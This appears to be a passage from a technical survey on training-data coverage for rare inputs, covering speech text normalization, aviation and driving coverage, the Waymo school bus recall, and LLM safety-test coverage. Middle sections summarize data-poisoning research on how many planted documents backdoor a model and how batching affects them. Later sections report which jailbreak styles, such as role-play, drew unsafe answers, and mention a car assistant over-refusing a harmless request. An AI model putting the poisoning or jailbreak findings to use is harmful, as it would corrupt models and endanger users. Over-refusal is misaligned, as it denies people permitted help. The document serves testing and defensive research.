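| Measures | 73.3% | 88.5% |
| Money | 89.8% | 92.4% |
| Cardinal numbers | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| Clock times | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| Fractions | 77.1% | 77.1% |
| Web and email addresses | 3.4% | 3.4% |

The gain for measures is the best evidence here that rules can protect a network when the form of its input changes, but the grammar gave no benefit for times, fractions or addresses. In Russian, it lowered accuracy on telephone numbers from 95.5% to 93.4% and on decimals from 77.6% to 76.5%.

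On the text that human annotators had corrected, the grammar changed 80 readings, all of them unrecoverable errors such as "ninety million dollars" for an amount in euros, and fixed every one. But 1,536 real errors remained, so it had removed only about 5% of the total. The group also tried applying the grammar during training and found no consistent benefit. Training this way loses any example whose correct reading is missing from the grammar, which would again affect unusual formats most.

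### A language model in front of a speech model

Developers can also have a general language model write out difficult expressions in words before passing the text to a speech model. Apple's PolyNorm does this with worked examples in the prompt, and *EmergentTTS-Eval* also tests this approach. It requires no new recordings or changes to the speech model. Unlike a hand-written grammar, the language model can handle formats that nobody has listed.

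Its effect depends on how many errors come from the text and how many from pronunciation. For example, it barely helped the Thai speech model on difficult items. The speech model cannot detect a mistake in the words it receives, and will pronounce a wrong price clearly. A covering grammar could supply the constraints that the NVIDIA group suggested adding to GPT-4, but the group did not test one. The model would again be unrestricted on formats missing from the grammar.

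### Rule systems written in 2026

Developers still write complete rule systems, especially for languages with little labeled data. *Tha* (Yath, 2026) describes one for Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. Khmer was one of the four languages in which Gorman and Sproat's learner read every number correctly from 300 examples. But the learner's grammars covered only cardinal numbers, and Yath notes that the researchers never released them. Google released hand-written Khmer rules but archived them in 2021.

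Khmer has no spaces between words, and short number words occur inside ordinary ones. For example, the word for "buffalo" ends in the word for "three". Tha therefore searches a whole line at once for the division into plain text and expressions with the lowest total penalty. Each character of plain text adds 1 to the penalty, while a whole expression adds between 0.3 and 0.6, whatever its length. An expression also cannot start or end in the middle of a syllable. Tha covers 17 types of expression and normalizes a typical sentence in 3.4 milliseconds on one laptop core, which is fast enough for a telephone system.

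Tha's readings matched those of Google's rules on the 274 cardinal numbers in Google's Khmer test files, except for 38 that differed only in the spelling of "seven". Yath also tested converting spoken words to written forms on 2,906 sentences. Tha changed 158 of them, and Yath judged 153 of those correct. Three of the five errors came from misspelled units in the source, and one came from reading the start of the brand name Volvo as the unit "volt". Yath did not compare Tha with a neural network or a language model, so the results don't show whether rules are still the better choice for Khmer.

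Rules can also misread an ambiguous format every time. Khmer writers often use a dot to separate thousands, so Tha treats a dot followed by exactly three digits as a separator. It reads the decimal 503.811 as five hundred three thousand eight hundred eleven. A developer can switch this rule off, but then Tha no longer reads 9.000 as nine thousand.

The spelling of "seven" had caused a more serious problem in the opposite direction, because Google's files use a spelling that follows the pronunciation and Tha's rules did not include it. Tha matched the first part of "seventeen" in that spelling as "fifteen" and left the rest as stray text. His own test cases had missed this because they all used the standard spelling. Once he added the variant, the number of correct cardinals rose from 228 to all 265, without any new training examples.

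## How many seeded examples to add, and what they disturb

Suppose a developer writes 300 sentences with day-first dotted dates, such as "04.03.2026", and mixes them into three million ordinary training sentences. The new sentences make up 0.01% of the data. Training updates the model once per batch of examples, so with 500 sentences per batch, only about one update in twenty would involve a seeded date. Repeating the 300 sentences a hundred times would raise their share to about 1%, but the model would then see each one a hundred times in every pass over the data and might memorize the sentences instead of learning the format.

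### Changing the proportions

A developer can instead remove common examples. Sproat and Jaitly kept only about one in ten ordinary words and punctuation marks, which shortened training. If their training text had the same mix as their test text, this also raised the share of tokens that need converting from 7% to about 44%. But the proportions among those tokens stayed the same. There were still 76 dates for every digit sequence, and digit sequences rose only from 0.04% of the examples to 0.24%. Removing some of the dates would help, but it would also discard examples the model needs for all-digit dates.

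Oversampling repeats the rare examples. *Class-Balanced Loss Based on Effective Number of Samples* (Cui, Jia and colleagues, 2019) warns that the duplicates slow training and make overfitting more likely. New sentences containing the same format are better than copies. *LECAT* (2026), which tests how models learn about categories from pretraining text, found a modest benefit from variety. Models trained only on repetitions of a fact about a category scored about four points lower than models trained on a mixture that also included exceptions and specific cases.

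Reweighting leaves the data unchanged and instead changes the loss, the measure of the model's error that training tries to reduce. Multiplying the loss on a rare example by 100 has roughly the same effect as training on 100 copies of it, without the extra computation. Cui and colleagues report that the obvious weight, the inverse of the format's frequency, works poorly on large, realistic data sets.

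### The effective number of examples

Cui and colleagues argue that each new example of a class adds less than the last, because it is more likely to resemble one the model has already seen. Suppose a class has *N* distinct kinds of example, and the first *n* − 1 examples cover *E* of them. The next one duplicates an earlier kind with probability *E*/*N* and otherwise adds one. The expected number covered is therefore 1 + (1 − 1/*N*)*E*. Starting from one example and repeating this step gives the effective number of *n* examples:

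*E*ₙ = (1 − βⁿ)/(1 − β), where β = (*N* − 1)/*N*

Each example's loss then gets a weight proportional to 1/*E*ₙ. With β = 0.999, *N* is 1,000, and the weights relative to a format with 100,000 examples are:

| Examples of the format | Effective number | Weight by inverse frequency | Weight by effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100 | 95 | 1,000 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 632 | 100 | 1.6 |
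| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Setting β to 0 gives every example the same weight, and moving it toward 1 brings the weights closer to inverse frequency. The formula improved image classifiers, but applying it to written formats takes some care. Cui and colleagues use one β for all classes because they have no way to estimate *N* for each. But a unit abbreviation such as "mA" has only one reading to learn, while telephone numbers vary widely. A thousand dates in one template would also count as 632 examples, though the model sees only one sentence around them. And if one of a format's ten examples has the wrong reading, a weight of 100 makes it count as much as 100 wrong examples of a common format.

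### Small models with a gap in their data

The effect of a missing case is easier to see in small models trained on artificial tasks, because researchers control all the training data. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a 59.5-million-parameter model to run programs step by step in a small programming language. In one version, the training programs never called a function without arguments. On a test program that did, the model got 7 tokens wrong in 3,544 steps, all around those calls, and the program failed. When the training generator included such calls, these errors disappeared.

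Another version of the model had seen too few long lists. Asked to copy a list of 52 entries, it wrote the first 107 tokens correctly, replaced one object's name with another valid name, and got the rest right. The output looked well formed, so the error was effectively unrecoverable. The full generator fixed this case too. Each comparison rests on one example, and the generators may have differed in other ways.

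Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides in Learned Transformer Programs*, could check every possible input because their tasks were small. One model counted how often each symbol occurs in a sequence of up to seven. It scored 100% on a sampled test, but for seven copies of the symbol 4 it answered "six". No training example had required the answer "seven", so the model had no label for it. A second model of the same design failed on 42 of the 335,922 possible sequences, all with a symbol that occurred six or seven times. When the researchers rebuilt the training data so that about 45% of it came from a generator that produced high counts, and retrained five models, none made an error.

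A similar recipe made sorting worse. These are the average results of five models for each mixture, again checked on every possible input:

| Training data for sorting | Failures out of 19,530 |
|---|---|
| Random sequences | 11 |
| 15% sequences with many repeats of one value | 101 |
| 30% sequences with many repeats | 230 |
| 45% sequences with many repeats | 48 |
| Random sequences without duplicates, plus 30% hard cases | 15 |
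| Random sequences without duplicates, plus 50% hard cases | 12 |

Every model trained on the 45% mixture sorted the five inputs made of six identical values, which the recipe had targeted, but failed on more of the others. The researchers' analysis suggested that repeated hard examples had displaced distinct ordinary ones. Removing duplicates from the ordinary data undid most of the damage, but on average the models still did no better than with random data.

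Lee and colleagues also changed how often numbers of each length appeared in the training data of a model that adds numbers, and its share of fully correct answers rose from 2.7% to 58.5%. But they also increased the amount of data and the size of the model's internal variables, so they could not tell which change caused the improvement. For a task that ranks symbols by frequency, the test set changed as well. A developer who adds seeded examples should keep everything else fixed and train a control model on the same number of extra ordinary sentences.

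### Whether the count or the share matters

Some of the best evidence comes from research on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants training examples that make a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger phrase. The trigger is a rare input, and the researchers control exactly how often it appears. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Planting 250 documents made every model produce gibberish after the trigger, but planting 100 did not. The 250 documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the attack's success depended on the number of planted documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text.

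This result is encouraging for seeded data, but 250 examples is not a safe target for a date format. The planted documents averaged 1,680 tokens, far more than a sentence with one date. Producing gibberish after a fixed phrase is also simpler than reading any date correctly, and the model had no earlier meaning of the phrase to unlearn.

Smaller models seem to need a higher share of rare examples. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, inserted invented tasks into the pretraining of models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters. Only the larger ones learned the rare tasks. The researchers suggest that raising a task's frequency may be cheaper than using a larger model. When they inserted 100 examples every 100 batches instead of one in every batch, the models learned the task less well, although the total was the same. They explain that updates from common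 text overwrite what a small model has just learned before the next rare example arrives. For a small speech model, this is a reason to spread seeded examples evenly through training. Souly and colleagues also found that packing many planted examples into each batch made them less effective.

Ordinary examples can strengthen the effect of rare ones. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user named Michael. A second model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the rate of German answers to prompts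 mentioning Michael peaked at 59% when his lists made up 30% of the data, and was zero when they made up all of it.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the model needs some examples without the name, because otherwise it has no reason to connect the German with the name rather than the task. This may also explain why Souly and colleagues found that the share of planted examples made so little difference in fine-tuning, since they always included one refused request without the trigger for each planted example. But the number of special examples still matters. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, cutting it from 600 to 100 while keeping the total the same reduced the effect from 77% to 8%.

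Unlike the number lists, seeded dates show the right reading openly, so they should have some effect without any contrast. The contrast matters most for ambiguous formats. If training data has 10,000 month-first readings of dates like "03/04/2026" and 300 day-first ones, and nothing in the sentences distinguishes them, a well-trained model will give the month-first reading a probability of about 97% and choose it every time. Multiplying both counts by ten would not change that probability, and raising the day-first share above half would make the model misread American dates. Adding a cue, such as the customer's country, and writing examples with each cue would teach the model when each reading applies.

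The evidence does not establish a single number of examples to add per format. In *Tolerance Principle and Small Language Model Learning* (2026), a small model learned a simple artificial rule from 300 to 500 examples over ten passes, while Gorman and Sproat's networks learned almost nothing about Russian numbers from 300 examples. A developer can train with 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 examples of a format and see where accuracy on new sentences stops improving. To separate the effect of a format's share of the data from the effect of its count, the developer can copy a design from *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026), in which Xiao, Bao and colleagues studied how models predict object motion. They kept rare cases at 5% of the training samples and varied how often the competing common case appeared, from equally often to 16 times as often.

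### Testing for side effects

A model may apply a new reading where it does not belong. After training on dotted dates, it might read "section 4.3.20" as a date in March. Similarly, *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025) shows that language models may use a newly learned fact in unrelated contexts. The probability a model gave to the text's key words before learning the fact predicts how much this will happen. Rewriting the training text or discarding some of the updates reduced the problem by 50 to 95%. Over-refusal, in which a language model turns down harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, is a related failure.

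Souly and colleagues test for this with phrases that resemble the trigger. A developer can do the same with section numbers, version numbers and IP addresses that look like dotted dates. The test should include several near misses for each seeded format, and the developer should run it before and after training, since the model may get some near misses wrong even before training.

Another test puts the seeded formats into users' own sentences to show whether the model has learned the format or only the template. If the model reads "04.03.2026" correctly after "Your appointment is on" but not in a customer's complaint, it needs more varied sentences rather than more dates. The developer should run this test after the last stage of training, because Souly and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text gradually weakened what the planted examples had taught.

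Losses on common formats are harder to detect because they can be tiny and still matter. If a format appears in one sentence in 10,000, a new error in one ordinary sentence in 10,000 cancels the gain from fixing that format completely. Ruling out such an error rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 cases without a failure, which is too many to label by hand. The developer can instead run the old and new models on 100,000 logged sentences and have a person read only the outputs that differ. Suppose 12 of these differences matter, and the new model is worse in 10 and better in 2. If the models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Retraining alone changes some outputs, so the control model trained without seeded examples should go through the same comparison.

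Developers may also want to include wrong readings with a label such as "do not read it this way". *Learning from Negative Examples* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested this idea on code with security flaws, using a 3-billion-parameter language model.

| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with the flaw |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Flawed code without a warning | 83.3% |
| Flawed code labelled "do not use" | 76.7% |
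| Descriptions of the flaws, without code | 33.3% |
| Secure code only | 10.0% |

The warnings hardly helped, and every output from the model trained on them also contained the warning text. Enkhbayar concludes that the model learned which text follows a warning, not what the warning means. The percentages look like counts out of 30, so the gap between 76.7% and 83.3% could be as small as two outputs, and the true benefit of a warning could be larger or zero. The study covers only code and small models, and it does not apply to training methods that explicitly penalize a wrong answer, because this model only learned to predict the next token.

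Until someone repeats the experiment with written formats, it is safer to train only on correct readings. Wrong readings are still useful in a test, where a program can search the model's output for "the third of April" or for the wording of a warning label.

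## Data-coverage requirements in aviation and driving

The developer of a speech system can decide alone how much data coverage is enough, but a company that wants to put a neural network in an aircraft also has to convince a regulator. Aviation regulators have begun to ask for evidence about the data.

With conventional aircraft software, engineers can trace each requirement to particular lines of code and check that the tests run every branch. Neural networks have no branches of this kind, so this check shows very little about them. Waiting for evidence from service takes too long. If a system meets a dangerous encounter once in 100,000 flight hours, showing that it fails in fewer than one encounter in 1,000 takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure, or 300 million flight hours. Regulators therefore want to know beforehand whether the data contain the conditions the system will meet.

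### The operating domain and two demands on data

An operating domain, which engineers usually call an operational design domain (ODD), is the stated range of conditions in which a system should work. For a car, it might include road types, speeds, weather and times of day. For a neural network inside a larger system, it is the permitted range of each input.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its expectations in a 2024 concept paper on machine learning. It asks for "coverage of the whole ODD by the test data set", as Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, quote it. The data must have two properties:

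- **Representativeness** means that the data follow the distribution prescribed for the operating domain, so that common conditions are common in the data and rare ones are rare.
- **Completeness** means that every relevant combination of conditions appears.

A data set can be representative or complete without being both. A log of 10,000 customers' dates is representative of those customers but may contain no dotted dates in Thai digits. The nine date cases are complete for pairs of values, but a third of them use Thai digits, a far higher share than most companies receive. EASA's paper sets no numerical threshold for either property, so developers have to propose their own.

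### Filling the state space of a collision-avoidance system

Stefani and colleagues, mostly at the German Aerospace Center, tried to measure completeness for VerticalCAS, a research system that uses a neural network to tell pilots when to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. The network has five inputs, most of them continuous, so the researchers divided each range into bins.

| Input | Range | Bins | Bins kept for the check |
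|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice to the pilot | 9 values | 9 | 1 |
| Combinations | | 55,296,000 | 192,000 |

The other aircraft's vertical speed had a single bin because that aircraft flew level in every simulation. The previous advice also had a single bin, because it doesn't describe the position of the two aircraft.

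Two physical constraints then reduced the 192,000 combinations further. The first removes states in which the aircraft are too far apart vertically to collide in the time left. A near mid-air collision here means a vertical gap under 100 feet, and the aircraft can close the gap by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. With τ seconds to go, the largest altitude difference that still matters, in feet, is

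*h*(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3τ)

Ten seconds before closest approach, this is 633 feet. At about 26 seconds or more, the whole range matters. The second constraint removes states where the aircraft are already moving apart, for example when the system's own aircraft is below the other one and descending.

The second constraint alone removes half of the 192,000 combinations, and the first removes another 19,584, leaving 76,416, a reduction of 60.2%. The simulation data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2,001 of the remaining combinations, or 2.62%. It covered 6,455 of the original 192,000, so the constraints excluded more than two thirds of the combinations it covered. This is probably because the simulated aircraft spent much of each run climbing or descending away from danger.

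Filling the other 74,415 combinations would take new simulations. The researchers' program lists the missing combinations, and an engineer converts each one into altitudes, speeds and times, runs a scenario that passes through it, and measures coverage again. One flight can fill many combinations, but only one or a few in each second of its approach. Each second beyond the first 26 has 1,600 valid combinations, so filling them all would take at least several hundred flights. Using all the values of the two simplified inputs would multiply the number of combinations by 288, to roughly 22 million.

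This standard is stricter than pairwise coverage, which EASA anticipates in its guidance for the parameters of the operating domain. Covering every pair of values from the three remaining inputs would take at least 6,000 cases before constraints are applied.

The exclusions are also questionable. Stefani and colleagues write that they discarded no safety-relevant combination, which is true of the aircraft's positions if the other aircraft flies level. But the network still receives the excluded inputs in flight. If it issued a climb advisory to a pilot who was safely descending away from another aircraft, it could create a conflict, and the completeness check would not have required testing that input.

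### Checking representativeness first

The same group published a companion procedure in August. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) check representativeness before completeness. For each input, the developer first chooses a target distribution, preferably from real flights. If there are none, the developer uses reference simulations, a physical assumption or expert judgment, in that order of preference, and records the reason for the choice.

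The next step compares the data with the target. The chi-squared test, a standard choice, turned out to be useless because it becomes more sensitive as the data grow. With 1.97 million rows, it rejected even data that matched the target almost perfectly. The researchers used two other measures instead. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*D* = Σ *P* log(*P*/*Q*)

where *P* is a bin's share under the target, *Q* is its share in the data, and the sum runs over all bins. The other, Cramér's V, is the square root of the chi-squared statistic divided by the number of rows. Both are zero for a perfect match.

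| Input to the vertical system | Bins with data | Divergence | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude | 89.65% | 1.04 (fail) | 0.17 (good) |
| Own vertical speed | 64.35% | 1.55 (fail) | 0.24 (moderate) |
| Time to closest approach | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.001 (excellent) |

The altitude data fill nearly 90% of the bins but fail on divergence, because most rows are within 500 feet while the target spreads over 2,800 feet in each direction. The two measures disagree partly because empty bins add heavily to the divergence. The researchers treat an empty bin as holding one millionth of the data, so a bin that holds 1% of the target adds about 0.09 to the divergence if the data leave it empty. Seven such bins are enough to exceed the failure threshold of 0.5. The researchers also assumed the altitude target instead of measuring it, and they acknowledge that real encounters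 concentrate near small altitude differences, so the data may be closer to reality than the target is.

Checking representativeness before completeness can save effort, because a developer who fills gaps first may write scenarios that later data would have supplied anyway. The stated reason for this order is that adding data to correct the distribution changes the mix of combinations and invalidates an earlier completeness check. That is only partly right, because new rows can fill gaps but can't open them, so a complete data set stays complete. If the developer corrects the distribution by deleting surplus rows, however, gaps can open, and the order matters a great deal.

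Filling gaps can also make the data fail the first check, because each scenario written for a rare combination moves the data away from the target. In the April example, one row for each missing combination would be less than 4% of the data and hardly matter. With 299 rows each, enough to show a failure rate below 1% if all pass, the new rows would outnumber the old ones eleven to one. A developer can avoid the conflict by keeping two test sets, a representative one for estimating how often the system fails in use and a complete one for finding where it fails.

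### Counting driving scenes

A driving scene is harder to describe than an aircraft encounter because it has no fixed list of inputs. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) turned each half second of recorded driving from Singapore and Boston into a graph linking the car to nearby lanes, crosswalks and road users. They then searched the graphs for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or following another vehicle, and counted how often each combination of patterns occurred. A combination's coverage is its count divided by a chosen target, capped at 1.

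Of the 179,144 Singapore scenes, 116,838 included a straight road and 287 showed the car on a roundabout. Another 5,457 matched none of the nine patterns, including one that appears to show a parking lot. These unmatched scenes can be used to find gaps in the list, as unexpected patterns can in a log of dates. They can't be used to find conditions within a listed pattern. For example, none of the nine patterns separates a school bus from other vehicles.

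The researchers lowered the coverage score for complicated scenes, then tested whether the adjusted score predicted the errors of a route planner trained on the Singapore data and run on the Boston data. Better-covered scenes had smaller errors, but the correlation with each of four error measures was only about −0.1, so the score accounted for about 1% of the variation. The planner sometimes did well in unfamiliar scenes, for instance by staying still behind a stopped vehicle.

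### Waymo and stopped school buses

Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop arm extended. In September 2025 a driverless car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed one in Atlanta while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October. NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely, since the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

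In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributed the problem to an August 2025 software release that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. The cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After the release, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus sometimes determined that it was in the bus's way and drove on. Waymo updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17, so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority, and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles in December. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

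The violations continued, and Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 in the school year by late November, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo said in a November 5 letter that the updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not yet have received them. The district asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus hours. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

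Waymo then collected data in early December, in a four-hour session with two of its cars and seven school buses from different manufacturers, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. The company said the session covered various light patterns and conditions. This is a form of seeded data, though Waymo has not said whether it trained on the data. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists further violations on December 11, 13 and 19 and on January 12, which brought the total to 24. That is roughly one per school week after late November, a sample too small to show that the rate had fallen.

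The January 12 incident had a different immediate cause. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles passed the same bus.

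In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query is not a finding that the fix failed. The period after the fix was much longer than the period before it, and NHTSA has kept the incident total confidential, so outsiders can't compare the rates. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), but that period includes the summer break, when few school buses run.

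### Correct behavior and unlisted conditions

A perfect coverage score would not necessarily have prevented the Waymo failures. The original fault appeared when the software changed, so the data's coverage could have been the same before and after. The fault also depended on the software's assessment that the car was in the way, which no list of road conditions would include. A developer could have found the fault by rerunning school bus scenes on every new release and checking that the car stayed still until the bus had finished its stop.

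In the April study, Stefani and colleagues call coverage necessary but not sufficient, because one scenario in a bin shows only that someone tested there. They borrow an older account of software testing, in which a test reveals a fault only if it reaches the faulty part, corrupts the program's state there, and lets the corruption reach the output. Covering a bin meets only the first of these conditions. To get stronger evidence, they suggest planting faults and checking whether the tests in each region catch them. Engineers can also use smaller bins where an error would matter most, though halving the bin width for all three inputs would multiply the number of combinations by eight.

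Operators can also narrow the operating domain. According to NHTSA, when Waymo found in 2026 that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix. Austin's school district had asked for a similar restriction. Narrowing the domain works only if the operator already knows which condition to exclude.

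Engineers rely on monitoring in service to find conditions that nobody has listed. Waymo's own monitoring recorded its first known case on September 22, when a car passed a school bus without receiving a citation. The school district could count violations because all of its buses carry cameras. Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety researcher, argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the same failures probably happen in places where buses have no cameras.

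## Coverage measures for safety tests of language models

Users of a chat model can type anything, so its developer has no limited operating domain to measure coverage against, as Waymo does when it restricts the roads and weather in which its cars drive. Safety testers instead collect requests that a model should refuse and count how often it complies. They usually sort the requests by harm category, such as violence, fraud or self-harm, and try to include enough requests in each.

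Sorting tests by category ignores their wording, which can determine whether a model refuses. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype BMW car assistant that refused a harmless request to turn off a reading light and the climate control and "kill the fan", probably because of the word "kill". Safety testers mostly look for the opposite failure, in which a model refuses a plainly worded harmful request but complies when someone rewords it.

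Ugarte, Valle and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRAL*, describe each request by three factors:

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Harm category | 14, including drugs and weapons, financial crime, privacy violation, self-harm and terrorism |
| Writing style | slang, uncommon dialect, technical terms, role-play, misspellings, question |
| Persuasion | evidence, expert endorsement, misrepresentation, authority endorsement, logical appeal |

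These factors allow 420 full combinations and 184 pairs of values. Suppose a test set has 1,000 requests in each category, all of them questions that use a logical appeal. It covers every category but only 29 of the 184 pairs, or 16%, and more requests of the same kind won't raise that figure. A test set can also cover a category but leave gaps in its subject matter. Ugarte and colleagues found that only one of 839 drug-related entries in BeaverTails, a large public test set, mentioned fentanyl.

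### How ASTRAL works and what it found

ASTRAL is also the name of the testing tool, which works in four steps:

1. The tester chooses the values of each factor and the number of requests per combination. The tool lists the combinations, or a covering array if there are too many. With these three factors, 84 cases are enough to cover every pair.
2. GPT-3.5 writes a request for each combination. It can draw on 20 earlier requests in the same harm category that had led GPT-3.5 to give unsafe answers. It also sees three examples each of the style and the persuasion technique, and can search recent news.
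3. The tool sends the request to the model under test.
4. Another language model, the judge, reads the answer without the request and labels it safe, unsafe or unknown.

The main experiment used all 420 combinations with three requests each, 1,260 in total, so it doesn't show whether the 84 cases would have done as well. For comparison, the researchers drew 1,260 requests from BeaverTails, 90 per category, and sent both sets to seven models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. On five of the models, at least two of the three versions of ASTRAL each found more than twice as many unsafe answers as BeaverTails. On Llama 3 and Vicuna, the best version found 22% and 31% more.

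The BeaverTails sample was already balanced by category, so category balance can't explain the gain. The simplest version used the earlier successful requests without style examples or news search. Adding the examples raised the number of unsafe answers for four models, for instance from 267 to 368 for Mistral, and lowered it slightly for the other three. Adding news search raised the total across all seven models only from 1,121 to 1,126, though the count for the older Llama 2 rose from 21 to 54. Every version used requests that had already worked on GPT-3.5, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of coverage from that of starting with successful attacks.

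Role-play was the most effective style, followed by technical terms, although neither worked well on the two Llama models. No persuasion technique stood out, so a tester could drop persuasion and write 15 requests for each of the 84 combinations of category and style, keeping the total at 1,260.

Coverage by labels also counts requests that have the right labels but don't test anything. One sample request that ASTRAL generated in the animal abuse category asks how communities could prevent cruelty to animals. A model should answer it, yet it still counts toward covering its combination of labels.

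### Coverage inside the model

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, try to avoid this by measuring how a model represents each request. They start with 100 harmful requests, spread evenly over the categories, and record the hidden states, the numbers that the model's middle layers compute for each one. A standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then finds the 64 directions along which these numbers vary most. Wei and colleagues treat each direction as a safety concept. The activation of concept *j* by a request *x* is

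*f*ⱼ(*x*) = *v*ⱼ · (*h*(*x*) − μ)

where *h*(*x*) is the hidden state, μ is the average over the 100 requests, and *v*ⱼ is the direction. Six measures use these activations. Three concern single concepts and three concern combinations.

| What the measure counts | Total possible |
|---|---|
| Concepts that some request activates strongly | 64 |
| Concepts that are among the two strongest for some request | 64 |
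| Ranges of activation strength that some request falls into | 10 per concept |
| Pairs of concepts that one request activates together | 2,016 |
| Clusters of similar activations that some request belongs to | 32 |
| Clusters with some request far from their center | 32 |

Each measure is the share of the total that the test set reaches. The fourth measure resembles pairwise coverage but counts only concepts that are present together, while a covering array also includes pairs in which one or both are absent.

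To validate the measures, the researchers added different kinds of request to a basic test set and checked whether coverage changed as it should. They tested three open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, using requests from two public benchmarks, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench. The table gives the average change in coverage, along with the average for five older measures based on individual neurons.

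| Requests added | RACC, SORRY-Bench | Neurons, SORRY-Bench | RACC, OR-Bench | Neurons, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful requests | +5.8% | +8.8% | +11.0% | +7.9% |
| Rewordings of requests already in the set | +1.7% | +7.8% | +6.7% | +21.7% |
| Harmless requests | +0.8% | +21.6% | +2.7% | +43.3% |
| Requests that had succeeded as attacks | +7.7% | +9.6% | +17.9% | +12.9% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless requests, so they are useless for judging safety tests. RACC rose most for successful attacks. It also rose by 52% when 100 requests came from ten harm categories instead of two. In another test, the researchers ranked batches of requests, half of them reworded or harmless, and kept the top half. On SORRY-Bench, ranking by RACC's combined score kept 70% of the useful requests, and ranking by the neuron score kept 25%. Random choice would keep about 50%.

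The second row of the table shows that rewordings barely raise coverage. Wei and colleagues count this as a success because they want the measure to ignore duplicates, but it is a problem for anyone interested in rare formats. A model may refuse a request in one wording and comply in another, so a tester who used RACC to remove duplicates might discard the one that the model complies with. The concepts they examined also correspond to topics, such as deception, harassment and violence, and none correspond to slang or role-play.

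The measure also depends heavily on the 100 starting requests. When a test set's harm categories did not overlap with those of the starting set, RACC's score was 25% lower than with full overlap. RACC therefore responds to the chosen harms, but a harm missing from the starting set will tend to look unimportant. Harmless requests can also score well. On OR-Bench, the request that contributed the most pairs of concepts, 276, was a question about how the model protects user data from hackers. RACC also needs access to the hidden states, which outside testers don't have for most commercial models. Wei and colleagues have tried it only on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

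### Whether higher coverage finds more failures

A coverage score is worth the effort if test sets with higher scores find more failures for the same amount of testing. Sorokin and colleagues compared several methods, testing with each for two hours. They described requests by eight factors, which included politeness and typing or speech errors as well as factors like ASTRAL's.

The search method STELLAR starts with 20 random combinations of factor values and has a language model write a request for each. A judge scores the answers from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). STELLAR then mixes and alters the factor values of the requests whose answers scored lowest, generates new requests, and repeats. Because STELLAR tends to find many similar failures, two newer versions also reward requests that differ from the failures already found, and replace some unsuccessful requests with new combinations. The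 first version picks these combinations at random, and the second picks those least like earlier failures.

This table averages the published results for six language models tested for unsafe answers. To measure variety, the researchers grouped all failures into types, took samples of the same size from each method, and counted the types in each sample.

| Method | Failures per run | Failure types in equal samples |
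|---|---|---|
| Search for failures only | 207 | 50% |
| Search for varied failures, random replacements | 115 | 60% |
| Search for varied failures, most distant replacements | 120 | 58% |
| ASTRAL | 82 | 48% |
| Selection by four-way combinations | 83 | 61% |
| Random selection | 77 | 65% |

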